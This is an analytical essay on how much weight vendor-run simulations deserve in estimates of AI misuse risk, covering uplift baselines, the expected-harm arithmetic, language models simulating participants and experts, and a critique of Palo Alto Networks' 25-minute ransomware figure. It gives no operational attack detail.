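# How much weight to give vendor-run simulations when estimating AI misuse risk

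## What misuse risk, uplift and vendor simulation mean

Misuse risk is the expected harm from people who deliberately use AI to do damage, such as by running a fraud, breaking into a hospital's network or building a biological weapon. Regulators, AI companies and network defenders all want estimates of it. The evidence is thin, and much of it comes from vendors, the companies that sell AI models or protection against AI-assisted attacks. Some of what they publish is based on simulations, which are computed models or staged exercises that the vendor designs and runs itself to stand in for real misuse.

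Vendors often report the main result of a simulation as a multiple. *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* (2025), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a simulated ransomware attack (the kind in which criminals steal or lock up data and demand payment) that took 25 minutes with AI at every stage, and puts the gain in speed at 100 times. A reader who already has an estimate of ransomware's annual cost should not multiply it by 100, but the right factor is hard to name because it depends on what the vendor compared with what, and on how speed affects losses. Statisticians can use a likelihood ratio to decide how far evidence should move an estimate, but they need a clear hypothesis first, because the ratio expresses how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

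### Capability, uplift and harm

Announcements of this sort tend to run three claims together:

- The model can do the task (capability).
- People do the task better with the model than with the other tools they already have (uplift).
- More damage will follow (harm).

Capability does not guarantee uplift, and uplift does not guarantee harm.

Developers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of problems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for experiments on AI users, notes in its glossary that a high score does not imply that the model's users will do better at real tasks. They may have managed well without the model, they may get the same help from a search engine, or they may be unable to act on the help they get. Red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous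 output from a model, has the same limitation. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that such exercises stop as soon as the harmful content appears, before anyone learns whether a user could use it.

The gap between capability and uplift narrows as models do more of the work themselves, but uplift still depends on what the attacker could already do. If a model can carry out an entire intrusion on request, a person with no skill gains nearly everything the model can do. A skilled gang gains less because it could already break in, though it may save time and wages.

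Estimating harm from uplift also requires evidence about attackers and victims. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then the US government's AI testing body, points out that serious harm usually requires a chain of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them. The rest may require equipment, a means of distribution or work in the physical world. Criminals may also have older tools that suit them better.

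Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), who both worked at Cisco, a seller of security products, discuss a historical case in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. Language models write good phishing emails, the fraudulent messages that trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password. If writing these emails had been the main limit on phishing, reported attacks should have jumped after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain registration service. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that email-writing was probably not the bottleneck, but allowed that attackers might be slow to adopt the tools. The figures end in 2024, so they don't show what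 attackers do with today's far stronger models, but they do show that a real capability can be in wide public use without much change in the number of reported attacks.

### The baseline

Uplift is a difference, so it needs something to differ from. The baseline is the result without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues propose writing uplift as a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it

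A U of 1 means that AI made no difference, and a U of 5 means that people did five times as well with it. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning flag for a new capability. A success rate that rises from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 has the same U as one that rises from 10% to 50%, but the first gain is 0.4 percentage points and the second is 40, so anyone estimating harm needs the two underlying rates as well as the ratio.

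Vaccaro and colleagues want the group working without AI to have search engines, documentation and whatever else such people ordinarily use, since taking those away lowers the baseline and inflates the uplift. They also recommend a run in which the AI works alone, so that experimenters can tell whether the person and the model achieved something together or the person merely passed on the model's answer.

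A matched baseline comes from the same task, under the same conditions and with comparable people. If the group with AI has an easier target or better hackers, the ratio mixes the effect of AI with the effect of those differences, and no later calculation can separate them.

"Uplift" and "baseline" have no settled use in the field. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that the research organisation RAND applies "uplift" to any rise in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI has used it for changes in performance from one model version to the next, with no people involved. "Baseline" can mean a control group that works without AI, or an earlier measurement of the same people. The earlier measurement is weaker evidence, because people may improve between two tests for reasons unrelated to AI. It therefore helps to check what a published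 multiple is measured against before considering its size.

### From uplift to expected harm

A simple decomposition connects uplift to misuse risk:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly finer version that splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year, and expresses the total as expected annual economic damage. It distinguishes efficacy uplift, the factor by which AI raises the chance that an attack succeeds, from volume uplift, the factor by which AI raises the number of attacks.

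The decomposition shows how AI can double an attempt's chance of success but raise total harm by much less. Suppose, as an invented example, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some kind of fraud, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. That gives 20 successes and an expected harm of $1.0 million. Now a vendor shows, correctly, that AI doubles the chance of success, but only a tenth of the attempts use AI. The other 900 still succeed 2% of the time, which makes 18 successes, and the 100 with AI succeed 4% of the time, which makes 4. The total is 22 successes, or $1.1 million, which is a 10% increase in harm from a 100% increase in the success rate with AI.

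In general, if AI changes only the chance of success and its users were typical attackers to begin with, expected harm rises by the factor

1 + (share of attempts that use AI) × (U − 1)

so the share of attempts matters as much as the uplift. Vendors' simulations rarely measure that share, and modellers have to pick one. Murray and colleagues define the added risk from AI as the amount that results when every attacker in the scenario makes full use of it. In the invented example that assumption would give $2.0 million. It is a reasonable way to ask how bad things could get, and a poor way to ask how bad they are this year.

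The correction can also increase the estimate. Suppose AI also saves labour for the fraudsters who use it, and they make three times as many attempts. Their 100 attempts become 300, with 12 successes, bringing the total to 30 successes and $1.5 million. A study that measured only success per attempt would miss most of the increase.

An attack usually needs several steps, all of which must work, so its overall chance of success is the chance that the first step works multiplied by the chance that each later step works given that the earlier ones did. If AI perfects a step that already works nine times in ten, the overall chance rises by about 11%. If it doubles the success rate at the step where most attacks fail, the overall chance doubles. Murray and colleagues did not ask their experts about steps with a baseline success rate of 85% or more, which leave little room for improvement. A demonstration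 that AI does one step very well is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often attacks failed at that step before.

The formula does not include speed. A faster attack does more harm only if the attacker uses the saved time for more attempts, defenders miss an intruder they would have caught at a slower pace, or the intruder takes more before defenders respond. Each of these is plausible, but measuring how fast an attack runs does not show that any of them happens.

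### Three things called simulation

The word "simulation" covers at least three activities, and they differ in how much they can reveal about people.

A computed model is a calculation in which the modeller describes the behaviour of attackers and victims as a set of numbers and works out what follows. A simulated human parameter is a number that represents human behaviour and that the modeller sets instead of measuring, such as how many criminals take up a tool or how often they try again. Using such parameters is reasonable, since in many cases nobody has measured the real behaviour, but it causes problems when a reader mistakes the model's output for an observation.

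Murray and colleagues are open about their use of simulated experts, so their work is a useful example. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. For one of them, ransomware against small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change as AI systems passed increasingly hard tests. To cover all nine kinds, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five fictional experts. The two sets of estimates can be compared for the ransomware case, where Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the estimates of uplift to total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

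In two of the nine cases, AI reduced the modelled risk. Murray and colleagues attribute part of this reduction to the fictional experts, whose ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the skewed baseline ranges and so lowered the average. That part does not reflect attackers' behaviour. The team calls its results illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

In a staged attack, researchers carry out the attack themselves on systems they have prepared. The 25-minute ransomware exercise is one example. The software really runs and the attack really succeeds or fails, so a staged attack can be good evidence of capability. But the attackers differ from real criminals in that they are salaried professionals, have no fear of arrest and chose the target. The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists this among the field's standing problems, because an organisation may be unable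 to reproduce a real criminal's time, resources and expertise, and a fully realistic attempt may be too dangerous or unethical to make.

A mock phishing exercise measures how real people behave. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) defines it as an organisation sending fake phishing emails to its own employees and counting how many fall for them. The employees don't know which messages are fake, and they read them during an ordinary working day. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 such emails sent to 19,341 university staff over 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020, and found that the staff clicked on 12.47% of them.

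A baseline that uses real people can still be unmatched, though, and two studies of staff training show how much click rates can vary with no AI involved. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, through ten different mock phishing emails over eight months. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, 1.8% of employees clicked on a message about updating their Outlook password, and 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. If an AI had written the vacation email and a human had written the password email, the comparison would have shown a seventeenfold "uplift" caused by the subject alone. Ho and colleagues could isolate the effect of training because they randomly assigned staff to training or to an untrained control group, and they found that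 training cut the average failure rate by only 2%.

The data from Hydari and colleagues also show why the groups being compared need to contain similar people. Employees who had clicked on one mock email clicked on the next 20% of the time, against 9% for those who had not, and most of that gap reflected lasting differences between individuals. The click rates of two groups of staff can therefore differ by a factor of two before an experiment starts. A click also does not necessarily lead to a loss. In the campaigns that asked for a password or similar credentials, recipients provided them about 3% of the time.

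### The two kinds of vendor

Security companies sell software that blocks attacks, training for staff, and investigations after break-ins. AI developers sell the models themselves. Both publish simulations of misuse that outsiders cannot easily do without, because each kind of company sees things that nobody else sees.

When a firm hires a security company to investigate an intrusion, the investigators learn how the intruder got in, how long the intrusion lasted and what the intruder took. Most of this never becomes public. Unit 42's 2026 incident report draws on more than 750 incidents from the previous year, according to BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds*. No university has a comparable collection. The companies that run mock phishing hold the click records of their customers' employees and can set terms for their use. The hospital system's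 contract with its supplier, Proofpoint, prevented Ho and colleagues from printing examples of the phishing messages they had studied.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute says a model's initial developer has the most insight into its design and capabilities. A developer can test a model before release or without its usual safeguards, and it can search its own records for people attempting harm. Lukošiūtė and Swanda relied on reports from OpenAI and Google to learn how attackers were using chat assistants.

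Skilled people are also scarce. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for their ransomware estimates, and nine agreed. Knowledge of biological and chemical weapons is even scarcer, and governments guard some of it closely. A vendor that already employs a team of attack specialists can run an exercise in a week, while an academic group might need a year to staff the same exercise.

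Independent estimates still depend partly on vendor data. Attackers publish almost nothing about their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Murray and colleagues therefore built their baselines from press reports, government and police figures, and data from security vendors. A reader who chooses an outside model over a vendor's simulation may find that its baseline includes figures from the same industry.

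## Simulations in which human behaviour is an assumption

Some published figures on how people respond to AI-assisted attacks were calculated without observing anyone. For example, the chief technology officer of Simbian, which sells AI agents for security work, wrote in an article that the company had adjusted "user behavior variables based on context quality", and that simulated click rates rose from under 2% to over 20%. Context quality presumably means how well a phishing email fits the recipient's job, colleagues and current business.

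Without the part about adjusted variables, this reads like a finding that well-informed phishing emails get ten times as many clicks. Simbian does not appear to have published the model, its parameter values or any supporting data, although it did describe the method of a different study, its April 2026 benchmark of AI cyber defence. The phrase about user behaviour variables is therefore the main clue to where the 20% came from, and it is enough to determine what the figure can show.

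### Why the output is not evidence for the input

The simplest model that fits the description has two inputs, the number of people who receive an email and the chance that each of them clicks:

clicks = recipients × click probability

The modeller chooses a click probability for emails with poor context, say 2%, and another for emails with good context, say 20%. In a firm with 5,000 employees, these give 100 and 1,000 clicks. To report a click rate, the modeller divides the clicks by 5,000 and gets back 2% and 20%, so the tenfold rise in the results is the one the modeller assumed.

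A simulation can make this harder to see by drawing a random number for each employee. One run may then give 94 clicks and the next 107, which looks like the scatter in real data. More runs bring the average closer to 2%, but only because the program was set to 2%.

When a model has several stages, even the people who built it can miss how its result depends on their assumptions. Suppose that an employee clicks only after opening the email and believing it. With poor context, the modeller assumes that 50% open it, 20% of those believe it, and 20% of those click, which makes 2% overall. With good context, the assumptions become 80%, 50% and 50%, which makes 20% overall. The modeller never entered the overall rates directly, and no single assumption rose by more than two and a half times, so the tenfold increase may be surprising even though it follows from the assumptions alone.

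If context made no difference to real employees, the simulation would still produce 20% with the same settings. The result is equally probable whether the hypothesis is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change anyone's estimate.

Another reason to give the settings some weight is that Simbian's staff may have seen many phishing campaigns and chosen 20% because it matched their experience. In that case the evidence is their experience, and readers should treat the number as an expert's guess from a company with something to sell, since using it in a simulation adds no support for it.

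The assumption that more context makes phishing emails more effective is plausible. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports click rates of 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for emails personalised by AI and 24.2% for emails personalised by humans. But click rates were highest among people with a low to medium amount of public information about them, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which more context always means more clicks. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) starts from the premise that some workplace details make a phishing message more believable and others make it suspicious. If so, a single "context quality" variable cannot capture how context affects clicks.

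### What such a model can do

Models with assumed inputs are still useful for working out what the assumptions imply. To see how, extend the phishing example past the click. Some employees who click will enter a password, and some stolen passwords will let the attacker in, depending on whether the firm asks for a second proof of identity at login. Suppose that a quarter of those who click enter a password and that one stolen password in ten works. These numbers are invented. If employees act independently, the chance that the attacker gets into at least one account is

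1 − (1 − c × s × m)^N

where c is the click rate, s the share of clickers who enter a password, m the share of stolen passwords that work, and N the number of employees. A sensitivity analysis reruns the calculation with different values of an uncertain input. The table does this for four click rates and adds two possible defences: training that halves the click rate, and a stricter login that lets only one stolen password in 1,000 work.

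| Click rate | Clicks | Accounts entered, on average | Chance of at least one | Same chance, clicks halved | Same chance, stricter login |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 2.5 | 92% | 71% | 2% |
| 4% | 200 | 5 | 99% | 92% | 5% |
| 10% | 500 | 12.5 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 12% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 25 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 22% |

The modeller has to decide which kind of harm is at issue before interpreting the click rate. If a ransomware gang needs only one account, the tenfold rise in clicks hardly matters at this firm, because the gang would probably have got in anyway. But if the damage grows with every account, as it might when a fraudster sends false invoices from each mailbox, the full rise from 2.5 accounts to 25 matters.

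The comparison of defences is more reliable, because the stricter login beats the halved click rate in every row. A security manager could therefore choose the stricter login without knowing whether Simbian's 20% is right. But that choice depends on the assumption that only one password in 1,000 gets past the stricter login, which the manager should check next.

The same method shows which input most needs measuring. The average number of accounts entered is proportional to each input, so the input whose plausible range spans the largest factor contributes most to the uncertainty. If the click rate could be anywhere from 2% to 20%, and the share of stolen passwords that work anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the first range spans a factor of ten and the second a factor of 100. Research money would therefore be better spent on measuring how often stolen passwords work. The formula also leaves out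 the effect employees can have on each other. An employee who reports the email may prompt the security team to delete it from everyone else's inbox, so the employees' outcomes are not independent.

Murray and colleagues did a more formal version of this analysis on their nine models of cyberattack. The four factors in their models multiply, so they used logarithms to work out how much each one contributed to a change in risk. For example, if AI doubled the number of attempts and quadrupled the chance of success, risk would rise eightfold, and they would attribute a third of the rise to attempts and two thirds to the chance of success. No factor dominated across the nine models. They also calculated how much knowing each factor would change the spread of possible total losses, and found that all four contributed similarly to the uncertainty. Better data on click rates alone would therefore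 not have settled their estimates.

### Calibration and validation

Estimating a click rate instead of assuming one requires observing people. Calibration means choosing a parameter's value so that the model reproduces measured behaviour. A firm might send an ordinary mock phishing email to 1,000 randomly chosen employees and a version with added workplace details to another 1,000. If 40 people click on the first and 100 on the second, the calibrated rates are 4% and 10%. With samples of that size, the 95% confidence intervals are about 2.8% to 5.2% and 8.1% to 11.9%, so the modeller should run the simulation across those ranges as well as at the central values.

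Calibration guarantees that the model fits the data used to set it, so a good fit to those data does not test the model. Validation compares the model's predictions with data that played no part in the fitting. For example, the modeller predicts the click rate for a new campaign, preferably with different messages at another firm, and then compares it with the measured rate. If the prediction is 10% and only 3% of recipients click, the original figure may have reflected something peculiar to one email. That could easily happen, given how widely click rates varied between messages in the hospital experiment described earlier.

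The measurement also has to match the parameter. Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* knew they were judging simulated phishing messages, which let the researchers ask for their reasons without sending phishing to real inboxes. The results can help a modeller decide which details are worth testing, but they are not click rates, and the study does not present them as an estimate of how often real phishing would succeed. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, reports on an analysis of 2.47 million mock attacks that makes the case for measuring not only clicks but also how often employees give away credentials and how often they report the message. Those are separate parameters in the model above, and a modeller cannot infer either from a calibrated click rate.

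### Language models in place of people

Experiments on employees are slow and need an employer's consent, so some researchers ask a language model to play the employee. They don't set a click rate directly, but their instructions to the model may still contain an assumption about behaviour. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026), language models play employees of the energy company Enron who receive an email and decide whether to click a link, download an attachment, ignore the message or mark it as phishing. The prompt includes a warning that the sender might be compromised and an instruction to respond while "taking particular care to avoid falling for phishing attempts". Real employees get no such warning with each email. A researcher who deleted that wording would probably get a different click rate, as Simbian would with different behaviour variables.

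The choice of language model can also affect a simulation's results in ways readers may not see. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes earlier work in which different models responded significantly differently when given the same written description of a participant. Only one of the models tested matched the simple expectation that the wording of a choice sways economists less than it sways laypeople.

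Researchers have tested many times whether simulated participants are good enough, by giving models tasks that human participants had already done. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work, which includes some real successes. In one project, researchers interviewed 1,000 people at length and built a simulated version of each. The simulations predicted a person's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the person's own answers two weeks earlier did.

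The results for experiments are less reassuring. The largest comparison in the review, by Cui and colleagues in 2025, covered 156 published studies in psychology and management. Language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in humans. These are upper figures and may come from different models. If one model had both rates, it would produce a significant effect about as often when humans showed none as when they showed one, so a simulated effect would have a likelihood ratio of about 1. This is the most important failure for phishing simulations, because a language model may predict that personalised emails get more clicks whether or not they do.

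Simulated participants also tend to exaggerate effects. Cui and colleagues and a separate comparison with 70 survey experiments both found that language models overestimated the size of human effects, even though simulated and human effects were correlated (at roughly 0.5 to 0.85 across the two collections). *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reports that where humans had shown a positive or negative effect, 50% of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Excluding human effects very close to zero, 54% of simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size, and they were too large more often than too small. Some simulated effects are too small, however. In a task about how comfortable people think their peers are, the median simulated gap between self and peers was 0.63 points, against 1.71 in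 humans. A modeller therefore can't correct simulated effects by shrinking them all by the same amount.

In smaller studies, results also vary with the model and the task. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), language models rated the accuracy of political headlines. Some models matched the direction of the human results, and others distorted the size of the effects. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), GPT-4o failed to reproduce human biases and introduced new ones.

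*What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared GPT's clicks with people's, though not on phishing emails. It used 12 studies in which 3,431 people had looked at pictures of websites, apps or diagrams and shown where they would click first to complete a task. GPT's clicks differed significantly from the human ones in 53% of the tasks. Giving GPT detailed descriptions of the participants did not help much, and neither did using a newer model, GPT-5.2, with step-by-step reasoning. All three researchers have ties to UXtweak, a company whose platform runs such tests with real people, so they have a commercial interest in finding fault with simulations. They ran each configuration only once, after trial runs had shown little variation.

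Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to this subject in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*. They turned 15 human studies of security and privacy into 30 tests and scored 12 language models from 0 to 100 on how well simulated people reproduced the findings. Every model averaged between 50 and 64, and newer or larger models did not reliably do better.

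Some configurations scored above 95 on tests of behaviour, but those scores need care. Each behaviour test compares how common an action is under two conditions. If r is the ratio of the two rates, in the direction that humans showed, the printed formula for ratios from 1 to 100 is

score = 50 + 50 × (ln r ÷ ln 100)

The formula for the behaviour score does not include the size of the human effect. Suppose people were 1.4 times as likely to disclose something under one condition as under the other. A simulation that reproduced this exactly would score 54, and one that showed a tenfold difference would score 75. A score above 95 requires a ratio of more than 63. A simulation loses points for getting the direction wrong but gains them for exaggerating, so a high behaviour score would not show that a simulated tenfold rise in clicks was accurate.

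Simulated participants can still do useful work before or alongside a human study. *UnexpectedParrots* uses them to try out a questionnaire, reading the models' reasoning to see whether different groups might interpret a question differently. Hullman and colleagues accept exploratory uses of this kind, but for confirming an effect they favour statistical calibration, which combines a large simulated sample with a smaller human one. In its simplest form, the calculation is

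corrected estimate = simulated average in the large sample + (human average − simulated average in the small sample)

Suppose that a language model predicts a 13% click rate across a firm's 10,000 employees. The firm also runs a real test on 500 of them, chosen at random, and 5% click, compared with the 12% the model predicted for that group. Subtracting this 7-point error from 13% gives a corrected estimate of 6% for the whole workforce. If the 500 represent the rest, the correction removes the model's average error, but the firm still has to test real employees to make it. The simulated data then add precision to the extent that they predict which employees click, and Hullman and colleagues warn that the gain may be modest when behaviour varies a lot.

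### Simulated experts

Estimates of how many criminals would adopt an AI tool, or how much more damage they would do, are harder to calibrate because nobody can test them experimentally. Modellers often ask experts instead. For their ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues used a modified Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. The scenario had ten uncertain factors, and for each the nine experts considered five levels of AI capability, represented by increasingly hard hacking tasks. Each expert therefore made 50 judgements per round, giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, a degree of confidence and a rationale for each. The process takes weeks or months, so the team used Claude instead of experts for the full set of scenarios.

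Claude's probabilities for ransomware were all within 15% of the panel's, but this is weaker support than it looks, because probabilities cannot exceed 1 and both Claude and the panel could see baseline values, which limited how far they could disagree. Quantities such as the number of attackers are not capped in this way, and Claude's estimates of them fell much further below the panel's. Because the factors are multiplied together, total uplift can differ more than tenfold even when the probabilities agree closely. For example, if two quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the panel's figure, or about eleven times smaller.

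The five simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. Murray and colleagues say this could be genuine agreement, but that five descriptions given to one language model also may not produce the diversity of real people. The narrower spread therefore doesn't mean greater certainty. Claude sometimes estimated less uplift from an AI that could do harder tasks, even though it was told that the AI could also do all the easier ones.

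The human panel's estimates also have flaws. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The experts whose guesses were furthest from the group's average should have given the widest ranges, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the panel. Nobody has measured the quantities that the panel and Claude were estimating, so the comparison can show how closely they agree but not whether either is right.

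Of the nine scenarios, phishing by amateurs showed the largest uplift from the AI systems available in late 2025. That estimate came from experts simulated by Claude, and one human specialist checked for implausible values. Claude's stated reasons were AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information about targets. The two benchmarks used to represent AI capability in the models consisted of hacking puzzles and software vulnerabilities. Murray and colleagues list the lack of any benchmark for manipulating people as a limitation.

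## Staged attacks without a matched human baseline

A staged attack produces observations, unlike a model with an assumed click rate, but these are evidence of uplift only when compared with a matched baseline. Unit 42, the research and incident-response arm of Palo Alto Networks, staged a 25-minute ransomware attack that is often repeated as a result but lacks such a baseline.

### What Unit 42 reported

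The fullest account, in Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2025* (2025), is only a few sentences long. The staged attack reached exfiltration, the copying of data out of the victim's network, in 25 minutes. The researchers got their factor of about 100 by comparing this with the two-day median for real intrusions Unit 42 investigated in 2024. They described the results as lab-based. Palo Alto Networks' announcement, *2025 Unit 42 Incident Response Report* (2025), used the phrase "controlled experiment", but neither document mentions a control group.

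In May 2025 Palo Alto Networks repeated the figure in the post that introduced its attack framework, and this time called the gain "powered entirely by AI". It credited agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act with little human direction, whereas the February report had mentioned only generative AI. The post describes seven AI agents, one for each stage of an attack, but illustrates them with hypothetical attacks instead of a record of the 25-minute run. It leaves out most of what a reader would need to interpret the time:

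- The target. An intruder can search a small test network much faster than a company with thousands of machines.
- The defences. Unit 42 does not mention whether security software was running or whether anyone was trying to stop the attack.
- The number of runs and failures. The 25 minutes could be the only run, a typical one or the fastest of fifty.
- Human help. The company writes that its framework needs "minimal input from the attacker", but not who chose the target or fixed errors during the timed run.
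- The same team's time without AI.

The amount of stolen data is also missing, and it can affect how long a theft takes more than the attacker's skill does. In one real case from the February report, a gang took 500 gigabytes from a municipal government within seven hours of getting in. Copying that much over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 67 minutes, so no AI could have completed the theft in 25 minutes at that speed.

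### Where the factor of 100 comes from

Unit 42's two publications report several durations that could have served as the baseline, and the multiple depends almost entirely on which one a reader picks.

| Time from compromise to data theft | Minutes | Divided by 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine days (average for 2021) | 12,960 | 518 |
| Two days (average for 2024) | 2,880 | 115 |
| 18 hours (attack on a university) | 1,080 | 43 |
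| Seven hours (attack on a municipal government) | 420 | 17 |
| Five hours (a quarter of 2024 cases were faster) | 300 | 12 |
| One hour (about a fifth of 2024 cases were faster) | 60 | 2.4 |

The last two rows are upper limits. The staged attack was at most 2.4 times as fast as any of the real intruders who finished within an hour, and it may have been slower.

The May post calls the nine days and the two days means, but Palo Alto Networks' *Today's Attack Trends* (2024) gives nine days for 2021 and two days for 2023 as medians, and the February 2025 report also gives a median for 2024. A mean can be much larger than a median when a few intrusions last for months. Suppose that five intrusions take one hour, five hours, two days, ten days and 60 days. The median is two days and the mean is more than 14, so using the mean would raise the factor from 115 to more than 800.

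Neither kind of average is a baseline for a staged run, because a two-day intrusion involves less than two days of work. Intruders sleep, attend to other victims and wait for accomplices. Often one group breaks in and hands the access to another. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an article on the annual report from Google's incident responders, reports that the median wait before that handoff has fallen from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds. Closing that gap saved criminals hours without making their hacking any faster. Other intruders go slowly to avoid setting off alarms. From their account, Unit 42's researchers seem to have had a target ready and nobody to hide from, so they would probably have taken less than two days even without AI.

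To see how much this matters, let T be the number of minutes the same team would have needed on the same target without AI. The published ratio then splits into two factors:

2,880 ÷ 25 = (2,880 ÷ T) × (T ÷ 25)

The factor 2,880 ÷ T is the difference between real intrusions and a laboratory exercise, and T ÷ 25 is the effect of AI on speed. If the team would have needed two hours without AI, the laboratory setting accounts for a factor of 24 and AI for 4.8. If it would have needed a full day, the setting accounts for a factor of 2 and AI for about 58. If it would have needed 25 minutes, AI did not speed up the attack, but the published ratio is still 115. Unit 42 has not published T, so its figures are compatible with all three cases.

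A study could measure T by randomly assigning several comparable teams to work with or without AI on identical copies of the target. This would be better than asking the same people to repeat the attack, since they would already know their way around the network. Researchers have shown that comparisons under shared conditions are feasible by testing the AI agent ARTEMIS and professional testers on the same live network.

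### How a laboratory result became a claim about real attacks

The 25-minute figure appeared in print before Unit 42 described any simulation. In November 2024, Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Predicts the Year of Disruption and Other Top Threats* forecast that the time to exfiltration would fall to 25 minutes for some incidents in 2025. The company gave no source for the forecast, though its researchers may already have run the simulation. In February and May 2025, it presented the figure as a simulation result.

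*The Ransomware Speed Crisis* (De Angelo, 2025), a September post on the company's blog, leaves out the simulation and states that some attacks "complete their objectives" in as little as 25 minutes. The post supports this with a link to the November 2024 forecast, so it uses a prediction about 2025 as evidence of what criminals were already doing. Its summary contrasts 25 minutes with nine days in 2021 and calls this a 100-fold acceleration, but the difference is about 518-fold.

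In January 2026 the figure became the title of a white paper, Palo Alto Networks' *The 25-Minute Ransomware Attack* (2026), whose page tells customers that ransomware attacks "now complete in as little as 25 minutes", more than 100 times faster than three years earlier. A month later, Palo Alto Networks' *Ransomware Attacks* (2026) listed three items as Unit 42 data: a mean of nine days in 2021, a drop to two days in 2023, and "fastest attacks completed in 25 minutes" in 2024. The list puts what appears to be the laboratory result in a series of measurements from real intrusions, and it switches from an average to the fastest case for 2024. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) is more careful, again stating that the company's researchers simulated the 25-minute attack.

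The reworded claim could still be true by luck, since attackers stole data within an hour in 19% of Unit 42's 2024 cases. Some of those thefts may have taken 25 minutes or less, but the company has not identified any such case. Of the three cases its February 2025 report used to illustrate speed, one took seven hours and another took 18. In the third, the intruders spent 40 minutes gaining control of a powerful account before they stole anything.

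Other security companies recorded faster thefts in 2025. The quickest in ReliaQuest's *Annual Cyber Threat Report* (2026) took six minutes. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) describes a group that tried to steal data four minutes after getting in. Attackers therefore do sometimes steal data within 25 minutes of a break-in. However, CrowdStrike's figure marks the start of the attempt, and a complete ransomware attack often includes locking the victim's files as well.

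These incidents give little support to the idea that AI produced a hundredfold gain. *Speed Wins When Identity Fails* (Feminella and Keyes, 2026), ReliaQuest's summary of its findings, attributes the speed mainly to how intruders get in. In 47% of incidents, the intruders had accounts with extensive privileges from the start, so they could skip the slow work of acquiring them. ReliaQuest's press release, *Threat Actors Achieve Lateral Movement in as Little as 4 Minutes* (2026), states that 80% of the ransomware groups it analysed used AI, automation or both, a figure that counts ordinary scripts as well as language models. It adds that the fastest attackers used scripts and legitimate tools. CrowdStrike's four-minute group telephones its victims and persuades them to install remote-access software, according to *CrowdStrike 2026 Global Threat Report Analysis*, a summary by the blogger fr0stb1rd.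 If people can start or finish a theft in four to six minutes with tools like these, a 25-minute attack with AI at every stage is not obviously fast.

A reader also can't build the series by combining different companies' records. The fastest theft ReliaQuest recorded in 2024 took four hours and 29 minutes, while nearly a fifth of Unit 42's cases that year took less than an hour. The two companies must be seeing different intrusions or timing them differently, and the gap between their figures is large enough to hide many real trends.

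### Simbian's scripts and XBOW's 40 hours

Simbian, the company behind the phishing model with adjusted behaviour variables, has also published a test of malware detection. It reports that security tools caught 95% of malicious scripts in their original form and about 25% of 500 rewritten ones. The design is better than Unit 42's in one respect, because the 95% figure used for comparison comes from the same kind of script rather than from somebody else's break-in. With 500 independent scripts, sampling error is about four percentage points either way.

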